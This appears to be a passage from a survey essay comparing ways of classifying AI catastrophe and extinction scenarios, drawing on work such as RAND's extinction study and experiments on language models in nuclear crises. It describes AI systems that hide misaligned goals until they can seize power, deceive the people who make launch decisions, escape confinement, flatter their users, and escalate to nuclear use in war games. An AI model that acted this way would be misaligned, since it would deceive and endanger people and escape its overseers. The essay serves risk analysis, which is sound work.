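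DeepMind's areas are the most practical for a developer because they distinguish a hostile user from a hostile system, which call for different defences. The developer can restrict who has access to a dangerous model, but that won't help if the model itself is the threat. The developer can also use the repository's 24 subjects as a checklist before releasing a product. But DeepMind's areas would be a poor basis for legislation because they have no clear place for a developer who intends harm.

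Researchers can use the repository to find neglected subjects, such as interactions between AI systems. Yampolskiy's grid may still help someone investigating how a model went wrong, because finding a flaw that arose in training requires a different search from finding one that a hacker introduced later. This distinction is becoming harder to draw because developers now keep retraining and updating models after release.

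## Sorting by speed, number of AI systems and capability

Several schemes sort scenarios by how they unfold, because a government can't tell from who is responsible whether to prepare for a fast disaster or a slow one. In the extinction ending of *AI 2027*, most people die within hours, while the farming story takes years. An emergency plan for shutting down data centres might help against the fast disaster but would do little against the slow one, in which no single day looks like an emergency.

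### Sudden and accumulated catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence turning everything into paper clips. An *accumulative* catastrophe builds up from smaller disruptions that each look survivable but weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

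A power grid illustrates how harm can build up unnoticed. Suppose ten lines share a city's load equally and each runs at 80% of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine take over its share and run at 89%. Now suppose demand rises gradually until each line runs at 91%. Nothing visible happens when the load passes the threshold of 90%, and the lights are still on. But if one line fails now, the other nine have to carry 101% of their capacity. When a second line fails, the load on the remaining eight rises to 114%, and soon the whole city loses power.

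Kasirzadeh thinks AI could push economies, governments and armies towards such thresholds, partly through feedback loops. For example, a government that uses AI to watch its citizens may provoke resistance and respond with more surveillance. In her illustrative story, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and distrust hampers every attempt to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

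This cyberattack is as abrupt as a decisive catastrophe, so the speed of the final event cannot distinguish the two types. A better test is whether the same attack would have brought down a healthier society. If people there would have repaired the grid and carried on, the catastrophe was accumulative, because it depended on the earlier damage.

One objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and is a reason to build better monitoring. But she leaves it to other work to set the thresholds, so nobody can yet use her model to tell when a threshold is near. Another objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but it doesn't explain why the survivors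 could never rebuild.

Distinguishing decisive from accumulative catastrophes helps in choosing safeguards. Kasirzadeh recommends guarding against decisive catastrophes through central oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative ones, she recommends many bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find.

### Losing influence while everything still works

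*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow route that requires no collapse. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they break down if they neglect people too badly. AI could remove that dependence.

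In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money from work. If AI systems work better and more cheaply than people, competition will push companies to replace their staff, as in the production web, and wages will disappear. The change could begin before AI systems can do the work, because students and employers have little reason to invest in skills that they expect AI to replace.

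Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined the communities who believed in it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas by themselves, an ideology hostile to humans could flourish without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give Sydney, a volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in 2023, as a fairly harmless early example of a cultural pattern that machines help to preserve. People shared their conversations with Sydney online, the conversations became part of the training data for later models, and models from other companies proved easy to coax into the same character.

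States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that had automated forces and lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens.

A healthy state might repair a failing economy by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Citizens would then rely for money on the goodwill of a state that no longer depended on them.

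In Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition could push people aside even if every AI system did what its owner asked and none plotted against anyone. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this.

### Who would lose control, and whether they would resist

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, objects that people can lose their wages and still own things. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. Most people might lose their influence, but a few owners and officials would keep theirs, so power would be concentrated but humanity would not be disempowered. Those few could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. The notes put the chance of everyone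 losing influence despite well-aligned AI at about a tenth of the chance of extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Ownership may protect people less than this suggests. Owners who cannot follow what their AI systems are doing may keep their shares but have little say in how the money is used. Ordinary savers would also struggle to buy a stake in the whole economy, since many companies never sell shares to the public. And an AI system can satisfy its developer without serving its users' long-term interests, so the protection depends heavily on how strictly one defines "aligned".

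The notes also sketch a version of the danger that their author finds more convincing. Hundreds of companies compete to sell AI systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. Customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down the risks. Those who insist on truthful AI fall behind, and some change their beliefs to fit in.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their scenarios include only feedback loops that make matters worse, but people who feel threatened by a technology have often organised against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already tried hunger strikes, industrial action and poisoning training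 data. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ.

This makes a smooth, worldwide loss of influence less likely, but it does not make the future safe. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and those it has pushed out, which could itself become deadly. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to predict and suppress unrest, which would make late resistance much harder than early resistance. This weakens the argument in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that a gradual danger leaves plenty of time to respond, because the time helps only if people act while they still have some leverage.

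Some people doubt that losing influence would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution and that few people regret it. The comparison is fair for a peaceful decline that leaves people comfortable, but not if people also lose the means to stay alive.

### From lost influence to mass death

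Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is booming. Only absolute disempowerment leads towards omnicide, so showing that people will lose influence is not enough to show that they will die.

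The most concrete link between the two is competition for resources. Machines need land, energy and raw materials, and if they use these more profitably than people do, prices rise beyond what people can pay. Suppliers may also stop maintaining the infrastructure that people rely on. This would kill almost everyone only if no government or wealthy owner kept feeding people, people could not support themselves outside the market, and the same happened nearly everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues explain the rise in prices better than these further conditions, and they call extinction only plausible. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* is more pessimistic and states that humans would be unlikely to survive the process for long, even if each AI system were aligned to its user.

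If a few thousand owners kept control of their machines and let everyone else starve, it would still be an omnicide because almost everyone would be dead, even though humanity as a whole would not have lost power to AI.

### One system or many

Stories about AI takeovers also differ in how many systems take power. This is independent of speed, as some well-known examples show:

| | One dominant system or project | Many systems |
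|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump in ability | "Brain in a box" | "Flash economy" |
| Steady progress | A growing lead | Production web |

In the "brain in a box" story, a single system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. In Critch's "flash economy", several systems do so within months and divide up the Earth and the space above it to avoid fighting one another. People enjoy free housing and plentiful goods for a year, but become dependent on machines that later use up the farmland and water. The production web reaches a similar end more slowly. A single project could also win without a sudden jump if progress became so fast that a lead of about a year was decisive.

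The number of systems affects what would prevent a takeover. One developer might stop a lone system by switching it off. In a production web, a competitor would soon replace any company that shut down its AI. But whether the systems cooperate matters more than how many there are. Critch and Tsimerman's takeover story has two AI systems that rule together, and in *AI 2027* the many copies of Agent-4 act as one.

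The scenarios also differ in how the systems acquired harmful goals. *Outer misalignment* means developers trained a system to pursue the wrong thing. *Inner misalignment* means the system learned a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Christiano's two-part essay "What failure looks like" has an example of each. In the first part, people train AI systems to reduce *reported* crime instead of crime itself. These systems gradually gain influence, and humans may survive with little control. In the second part, systems that learned unrelated goals behave well while they are weak, then seize power during a crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack.

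The degree of outer misalignment affects how much warning people get. AI systems trained only to maximise industrial output would have no reason to spare anyone, because deaths would not lower their score, but they would probably cause obvious accidents early on. Systems trained to make the world look good by many detailed measures would cause fewer visible accidents, so people would have fewer warnings that something was wrong. These systems might leave some people alone, because mass death would be hard to hide from so many measures.

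### Different dangers at different levels of ability

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort scenarios in a grid. The rows are levels of AI ability, which suggest how long people have to prepare. *Narrow* AI is good at particular tasks. *Young* AI is slightly better than humans and can improve itself, but still has to fight for its survival. *Mature* AI has taken over the Earth. The columns show whose agency is behind the catastrophe, which suggests whom to watch. Examples include people who make mistakes, people who want to kill, an AI system with the wrong goals, and many parties competing with one another.

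A grid can draw attention to scenarios that a list would miss. For instance, Turchin and Denkenberger's category of young AI with the wrong goals includes a confined system that causes a disaster in order to escape. Their grid also has a column for catastrophes that happen because there is no AI to prevent them, though few people would call those AI omnicides.

They mainly claim that different types of catastrophe dominate at each level of AI capability. Narrow AI is dangerous largely because of the people who use it, such as terrorists with swarms of armed drones. A young AI might kill to gain power, and a mature one might kill while carrying out its goals. They expect the danger to peak after the first self-improving AI appears and before AI achieves global power.

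By late 2026, AI had not followed these levels in order. The best systems were superhuman at some work but not all, so they fit neither the grid's narrow level nor its young one. They were already helping to develop their successors, though Turchin and Denkenberger had linked the start of self-improvement to roughly human-level AI. The survey they relied on put the chance of human-level AI arriving by 2061 at 50%. In the Hugging Face hack, AI agents took over the computers that were testing them, which looks like an early version of a young AI's escape. There was still a danger that terrorists would misuse AI.

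The claim is therefore more convincing in a weaker form, that new abilities add new dangers without removing the old ones. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can use past cases to settle which danger dominates. But a government that waited for AI to reach the next level before preparing for its dangers could easily be too late.

### Degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, rank outcomes by how bad they are and how hard they are to stop. From 130 works they collected 40 scenarios involving loss of control, of which only 12 had outcomes concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They distinguish three degrees:

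- *Deviation* causes limited harm and is easy to contain. An AI agent that buys something when its user only asked for the cheapest option is an example.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it. In one scenario, AI locks administrators out of critical systems, slowing hospitals and ports until people take the systems offline.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

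A deviation becomes a bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure based on a threshold that the American government has used for national emergencies. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. None is a deviation, which suggests that researchers usually mean something much worse than that when they write about loss of control.

Stix and colleagues convert damage in dollars, *D*, into a score from 0 to 100:

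score = 100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

An event costing $1.4 billion scores 62, and extinction, valued at $550 trillion, scores 100. Because the scale is logarithmic, a disaster one tenth as costly as extinction still scores 93. The chart has separate axes for severity and persistence but uses the same estimate for both, so it cannot distinguish a terrible event that ends quickly from a milder one that nobody can stop, although these call for different responses.

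The scale also fits omnicide imperfectly. If an AI system released a plague that killed 99.99% of people and then died out, the survivors might recover, so this omnicide could count as bounded under these definitions. Stix and colleagues leave out disempowerment because it is very uncertain, so the scale has no place for a peaceful, permanent loss of influence. The scale works better for deciding how urgently to respond to an incident than for distinguishing between omnicides.

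### Scoring a scenario on several dimensions

A decision tree puts each scenario in one class. The alternative is to answer several questions about it and keep all the answers. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses seven dimensions to describe six broad risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. Chin did not score Critch and Tsimerman's stories, but the same questions apply to them:

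| Dimension | Question | Farming story | War over red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause harm? | Unintentional | Intentional |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something harmful, or fail at something useful? | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | Do humans, AI systems or both cause it? | Both | Both |
| Polarity | Does it come from one agent or from several interacting? | Multi-agent | Multi-agent |
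| Linearity | Do feedback loops or cascades drive it? | Non-linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Does it harm people who had no part in it? | Externalised | Externalised |
| Order | Is the harm direct, or a consequence of an earlier effect? | Second-order | First-order |

Critch and Tsimerman put these stories in different classes because their scheme considers only intent, but the scores show that the stories have much in common. In both, the machines do their jobs well and the danger comes from many parties reacting to one another. Chin pairs each answer with countermeasures, which for multi-agent risks include mapping how the agents interact. Such mapping could help in both stories, but someone looking only at the intent classes might not notice this.

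Disputed details also affect a scenario's scores less than its class. If the governments had authorised their drones only to shoot down other drones, the war would move to the unintentional class in Critch and Tsimerman's scheme, but only one of its seven answers in the table would change.

The result is harder to use, however. Even without allowing "variable" as an answer, seven dimensions with two or three options each give 192 possible combinations, far too many to plan for separately. Counting the answers two scenarios share doesn't solve this, because it treats every dimension as equally important, when a difference in intent may matter more to a court than all the other differences together.

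The answers also depend on judgement. Someone could call the drones' excessive counterattacks a failure rather than a success. Chin rates the competency of gradual loss of control as "variable" in the main discussion but "competent" in the summary table. Chin also scores chemical, biological and nuclear attacks as harming only those directly involved, although most victims of a plague would have had nothing to do with its release.

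Chin's seven dimensions don't measure how many people would die, which is their most serious omission for classifying omnicide. The scores for biological attacks and cyberattacks differ only in the entity responsible, even though a plague could kill far more people than a blackout.

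## Checking whether a scenario could kill everyone

Chin's scores can show that two scenarios resemble each other, but not whether either would kill almost everyone. The intent classes don't help either, because they apply only to futures already judged to be omnicides. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's own stories, a conflict between robotics companies and governments ends with the death of "most humans", which could mean 60% of people or 99.9%.

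Sienicki and Sienicki divide a typical catastrophe into four steps: AI causes real damage, the damage spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and the survivors cannot preserve or rebuild what they need. Each step requires its own evidence. If a model designs a dangerous virus in a test, that is some evidence of how a catastrophe might begin, but almost none of how it would reach a village in the Arctic.

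### How harm starts, spreads and reaches the last people

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides any threat to humanity into three stages: *origin* (how it starts), *scaling* (why people don't stop it before it becomes global) and *endgame* (how it reaches everyone). Each stage has its own layer of defence. *Prevention* keeps a catastrophe from happening, *response* keeps it from becoming global, and *resilience* allows some people to survive and recover if it does. A threat has to get through all three layers to cause extinction.

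The class at the origin stage depends on how many people it takes to cause the harm and on what they know and want:

| | Few people cause it | Many people cause it |
|---|---|---|
| They don't foresee the harm | Unseen risk | Latent risk |
| They foresee it but don't intend it | Accident risk | Commons risk |
| They intend it | Malicious risk | Conflict risk |

Natural risks, such as asteroids, form a seventh class because nobody causes them. The boundary between few and many people is roughly 100,000 to a million, so a company counts as few and the population of a major power as many. Asbestos never threatened the species, but it was a latent risk because people used it widely before anyone realised that it damaged health.

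Prevention depends on the class of risk. Regular searches for new hazards help against unseen and latent risks, while fail-safe designs and insurance help against accidents. Commons and conflict risks call for cooperation between countries, and malicious risks call for work against extremism.

Two of the three classes of scaling are *large* and *leverage* risks. A *large* risk, such as a big asteroid impact, does global damage before anyone can react, so people can only prepare in advance. A *leverage* risk grows enormously in a few steps, usually through a system that concentrates power. For example, a handful of people in a chain of command could start a nuclear war, and blocking a single step could prevent it.

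A *cascading* risk grows through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does. Cascades usually give people the most opportunities to respond, unless they move too fast, go unnoticed for too long or undermine the trust that cooperation requires. A cascade can also disable the response, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise, for example, against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer.

The endgame has five classes:

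- *Ubiquity:* the harm is everywhere that people could live, like a poison spread throughout the atmosphere.
- *Vector:* people carry the harm with them, as they do a disease.
- *Agency:* someone or something deliberately tries to reach everybody.
- *Habitat:* the environment can no longer support human life.
- *Capability:* humanity loses an ability it needs and dies out later, perhaps after thousands of years.

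Isolated, self-sufficient shelters could help against a disease or a ruined habitat, but would probably help less against an intelligent attacker, which can anticipate where people will hide.

A threat belongs to one class at each stage, so two disasters involving the same weapons can fall into different classes and need different defences. Suppose a false alarm sets off a nuclear war, and dust and smoke block so much sunlight that nobody can grow food. This is an accident that scales through leverage and kills everyone by destroying their habitat. If a conventional war turns nuclear instead, and the survivors never rebuild, it is a conflict that scales through leverage and ends in a loss of capability. Better warning systems would help with the false alarm but do little about the escalating war. Food stores would matter most in the nuclear winter.

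The endgame question needs a small change for omnicide, because a few survivors make no difference to the definition. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that anything deadly enough to kill 99.9999% of people must have a way to reach essentially everyone. The classes therefore still apply, except that a slow loss of capability may end in extinction without killing anyone.

Their own AI example is a system that unexpectedly learns to improve itself and then kills humans so that they can't interfere with its goals. They classify its origin as unseen, its scaling as leverage and its endgame as agency. The origin was unseen because nobody knew of an algorithm that could behave this way. But by 2026 people who build AI systems were warning publicly that AI could kill everyone, so the same event would now be classified as an accident, or as a commons risk if many developers had raced ahead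 despite the warnings. Safe design and agreements between competitors are now more relevant to preventing it than searches for unknown hazards.

### The RAND study

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines in more detail whether AI could kill everyone. They wrote it at RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's main findings.

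The researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then looked for a counterexample, excluding any global catastrophe that left survivors. They considered only whether an AI system could kill everyone and set aside whether it would have a motive to do so.

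The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer explains that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to target everyone or to contaminate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

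*How AI could put humanity at risk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) says the RAND report concluded that strict safeguards make it impossible "at present" for AI to start such a war, but that this could change if governments gave AI models a part in launch decisions or if the models gained unauthorised access. The RAND report also considers AI that deceives the people who make launch decisions. Human survival therefore depends less on the safeguards than on the limited effects of the weapons.

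Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reported in 2026 that the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health gave both nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI "extinction potential" this century. An accompanying editorial in The Lancet described the likelihood of both as low. The commission warned that famine after a nuclear war would affect every region. But such a famine could still leave survivors in every region, so this is better evidence for a global catastrophe than for extinction.

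The size of the arsenals matters more. In a panel discussion reported by The Debrief, RAND researcher Edward Geist agreed that today's weapons probably could not cause extinction, but thought a country could build an arsenal that plausibly would. RAND's finding is therefore less reassuring about the war over automated red lines, in which machines keep fighting as the populations they serve die out and might also keep making weapons.

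*Pathogens.* The team judged that an engineered pandemic could in principle be lethal enough and spread far enough to threaten extinction, but that some communities would isolate themselves. An AI system would have to find and kill those people after the society that supplied its electricity had collapsed. The team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, and could not rule it out.

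*Geoengineering* means deliberately changing the Earth's climate. Vermeer does not expect ordinary global warming to cause extinction, even if AI accelerated it, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave no habitable refuge. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

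These results only partly support the starting hypothesis, since just one of the three cases clearly fits it. The researchers also examine the methods mainly one at a time, although they acknowledge that a capable attacker might combine several and that a population reduced by one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the deadliest accident in aviation history to illustrate how one event can weaken the defences against another. A terrorist attack had closed one airport, and so many planes were diverted to another that aircraft had to taxi on the runway, where two of them collided.

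RAND's results are also easy to misread as results about omnicide. A nuclear war that left 8 million people alive would support the finding on nuclear weapons, even though it would kill about 99.9% of humanity.

### Four things an AI system would need

Vermeer and his colleagues conclude that an AI system could cause extinction only if it had all of the following:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
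2. control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical factories;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection until it is too late;
4. the ability to continue operating without humans to maintain it.

An AI attack that killed most people would also stop the power stations and repair crews that today's computers depend on. The AI might therefore shut down before it had found all the survivors.

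The extinction ending of *AI 2027* meets this requirement because Consensus-1's robot economy no longer needs people. Its drones would not lose power halfway through, so they could keep hunting survivors. The scenario may still be unlikely.

The requirements apply less well when humans and AI systems share the work. The terrorists who rehearse in simulated worlds already want everyone dead, so their AI systems don't need that objective. The terrorists can also hide the project and carry out physical tasks, but they cannot easily provide a way to finish the killing after they and everyone around them have died. Someone checking this kind of plot should therefore ask what the group and its machines could do together, and which of those abilities would remain after the group died.

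### An AI system with unlimited time

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND chose the wrong test, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. It cites the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or about 0.01%. An AI system could similarly take control by showing that resistance was hopeless, manipulating what people believe or paying them to help. Once in control, it could kill the remaining humans by any method and over any length of time.

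This is a strong objection, because control would remove most of the obstacles that RAND identified. An AI system that ruled the world would already run the key physical systems. It would not need to hide from people who could not stop it, and it could work for decades on machines that maintain themselves. Of the four requirements, only the objective would remain in doubt. In Critch and Tsimerman's takeover story, the harvest likewise begins only after the AI systems have won and no longer need people.

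The Observatory also doubts that anyone can list all the methods available to a system much more intelligent than its opponents. RAND found obstacles to three methods, which is good evidence about those three but weak evidence about methods nobody has thought of.

RAND's narrower question is still worth asking. An AI system that controlled the world could kill everyone, almost by definition, so the remaining disagreement is about whether a system could gain that control and keep it. The Rotterdam example doesn't settle this, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, and Germany lost control of the Netherlands within five years. Human rulers also grow old or are overthrown, while the objection depends on an AI ruler staying in power for as long as it likes. Someone who relies on unlimited time has to defend that assumption as well as the claim that the system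 would use its power to kill.

The narrower question also has clearer practical answers. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting powerful greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. These measures would make a sudden attack harder while humans still govern, and they would be useful even if no AI system ever attacked. They would do little after a permanent loss of control, because humans could no longer enforce them. RAND's study therefore covers only part of the AI class, attacks by systems that have not yet taken control.

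### Whether extinction could happen by accident

Vermeer says in Scientific American that none of the team's extinction scenarios "could happen by accident". The report, as quoted by The Sociable, says that extinction in the three cases is not plausible unless some actor intentionally seeks it. Much of the apparent conflict with Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional class comes from differences in scope and wording.

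RAND's claim covers only three methods, and the farming story uses none of them. The claim is also about extinction, whereas an omnicide can leave some survivors. If a virus leaked from an AI-run laboratory and killed all but a million people, it would be an unintentional omnicide even though nobody hunted down the survivors.

"Intentional" also means something different in each work. RAND requires an actor to be seeking human extinction, while Critch and Tsimerman require only an intent to kill somebody. The company that releases a pathogen to protect its staff therefore commits intentional omnicide by their definition but not by RAND's. Of Critch and Tsimerman's five stories, only the one about terrorists has characters who clearly want everyone dead for its own sake. If RAND's claim applied to every method, it would cast doubt on extinction in most of the stories, including some in the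 intentional classes.

Researchers disagree about whether an unintentional process could reach the last people. RAND's reasoning suggests it could not, since isolated communities would survive unless someone pursued them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues agree that a threat is very unlikely to reach everyone by chance, but in their scheme a poisoned atmosphere or a ruined habitat could also reach everyone without anyone pursuing the survivors.

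The RAND team considered a ruined habitat but ruled out accidental geoengineering, because anyone making enough of the gases would have to hide the work from human observers. This assumes that observers who noticed could stop it. In the farming story, everyone can see the farms closing, and people protest, but they no longer have the power to reopen them. A machine economy that did not need a cool climate could overheat the Earth just as openly. RAND's claim about accidents is therefore much more convincing for a world that humans still govern, and it depends on the assumption that the Existential Risk Observatory attacked.

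### Two stories, stage by stage

The farming story and the robotics story have different weak points. Neither Cotton-Barratt's team nor Critch and Tsimerman classified these stories by stage, so the placements below are interpretations:

| Stage | An automated economy abandons farming | Robotics companies fight governments |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Commons | Malicious, within a wider conflict |
| Scaling | Cascading (**weakest link**) | Leverage, then cascading |
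| Endgame | Habitat | Vector (**weakest link**) |

The farming story has a fairly believable origin. It is a commons risk because many landowners together cause deaths that people foresee but do not intend.

Scaling is harder to explain, because almost every region has to make the same choice. If regions containing 5% of humanity kept their farms and fed themselves, about 415 million people would survive and there would be no omnicide. Critch and Tsimerman also describe a world in which some countries ban people from owning highly intelligent robots while others still allow it. Some governments might therefore protect farmland too, especially after watching their neighbours starve. Such a slow cascade gives people many chances to respond.

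The best reply is that people have already lost their economic and political power by the time food runs short. Competition for land provides a motive but doesn't by itself explain a worldwide result. A convincing scenario would also need a reason why no country protected its farms earlier, or an account of how machines elsewhere overcame the countries that did.

If farming did end almost everywhere, the endgame would be less of a problem for the scenario. People who fish, forage or garden in remote places might survive, since the machines kill rebels but do not search for everyone else. A few thousand such survivors would prevent immediate extinction, but the outcome would still be omnicide.

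In the robotics story, a small group of executives does deliberate harm. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count a risk as malicious even if the people behind it do not want humanity to go extinct, much as Critch and Tsimerman do with transferred intent. The harm could also plausibly scale, because one decision sends out drones in many places and the disease then spreads from person to person. Governments and companies are already fighting one another, which would hamper a joint response.

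The endgame is weak because the attackers want some people to live. They have vaccinated their own employees, and they need someone to negotiate with. The company meets three of RAND's requirements, since it commands robots, hides its laboratory and can keep its machines running without the outside economy. But it does not want extinction, and nothing in the story suggests that it pursues isolated communities. If it has a few thousand vaccinated employees, they alone might rebuild the population.

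The story could still end in omnicide if the disease killed nearly everyone outside the company before people could isolate themselves. A network of remote shelters, staffed all year and stocked with food, would make that less likely. In the farming story, the same shelters would only delay the deaths, because their occupants would eventually run out of food and find no farmland outside.

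## Comparing the classes with evidence from current AI systems

The weak points of the farming and robotics stories were identified by reasoning alone. Since 2025, researchers have also tested parts of such scenarios in experiments, and a few real incidents have provided further evidence. Each result bears on only one or two steps of a scenario.

### States and the decision to escalate

In the war over automated red lines, governments give machines the authority to attack, and the machines respond too aggressively. Experiments with language models provide evidence about this aggression. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games.

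On every turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without knowing the other's choice. The announcement could be a bluff. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation imitated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew that it was an accident.

At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose a slightly less extreme action that an accident then escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight available actions that involved making concessions.

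Time pressure seems to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the other details of those scenarios. Each model also played only 14 times, counting both sides when it faced itself, so one game shifts a percentage by about seven points.

A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), produced less alarming results. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying which country the model advised and how the text described the danger. Each question was asked five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons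 in fewer than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models cannot fully explain the contrast. Some of it arises because Payne counted games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28% of 16-turn games, which is still far below 64%. The rest probably comes from the game, in which a crisis built up over many turns and one side had to lose.

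Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers to the same question agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some answers but not others. A government that tested a system only once before installing it could easily get a misleading result. The study has no human comparison, so we cannot tell from these figures whether a model would be more dangerous than the adviser it replaced.

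Neither study tests whether a government would let a machine decide. Public policy on nuclear weapons is mildly reassuring. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have endorsed human control in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (last reviewed July 2026). A human "in the loop" must select the target and authorise the attack, while a human "on the loop" can only interrupt a machine that would otherwise go ahead.

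The seven states have not agreed on what their promises mean, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce them. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, also found no shared definitions. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the nine opponents, although all four have promised human control themselves. They may have objected because the resolution covers communications as well as launch decisions.

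Talks have gone no better since. The 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons repeated the demand on 4 December 2026, but all nine nuclear-armed states had stayed away from the conference, The Straits Times reported in *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

Competition could also weaken the promises. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit, because automated launch decisions might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system intended to allow retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders.

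Even if the promises were kept perfectly, most of Critch and Tsimerman's war story could still happen, because its fleets consist of drones and the promises mainly concern nuclear weapons. The simulations show that language models can escalate when put in charge of a nuclear arsenal, but a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and no experiment has examined a long war between automated fleets.

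### Companies and rulers who no longer need staff

The robotics story requires a company whose leaders can fight a government without their own people stopping them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could make this easier, since a leader whose AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and technicians no longer has to win those people over.

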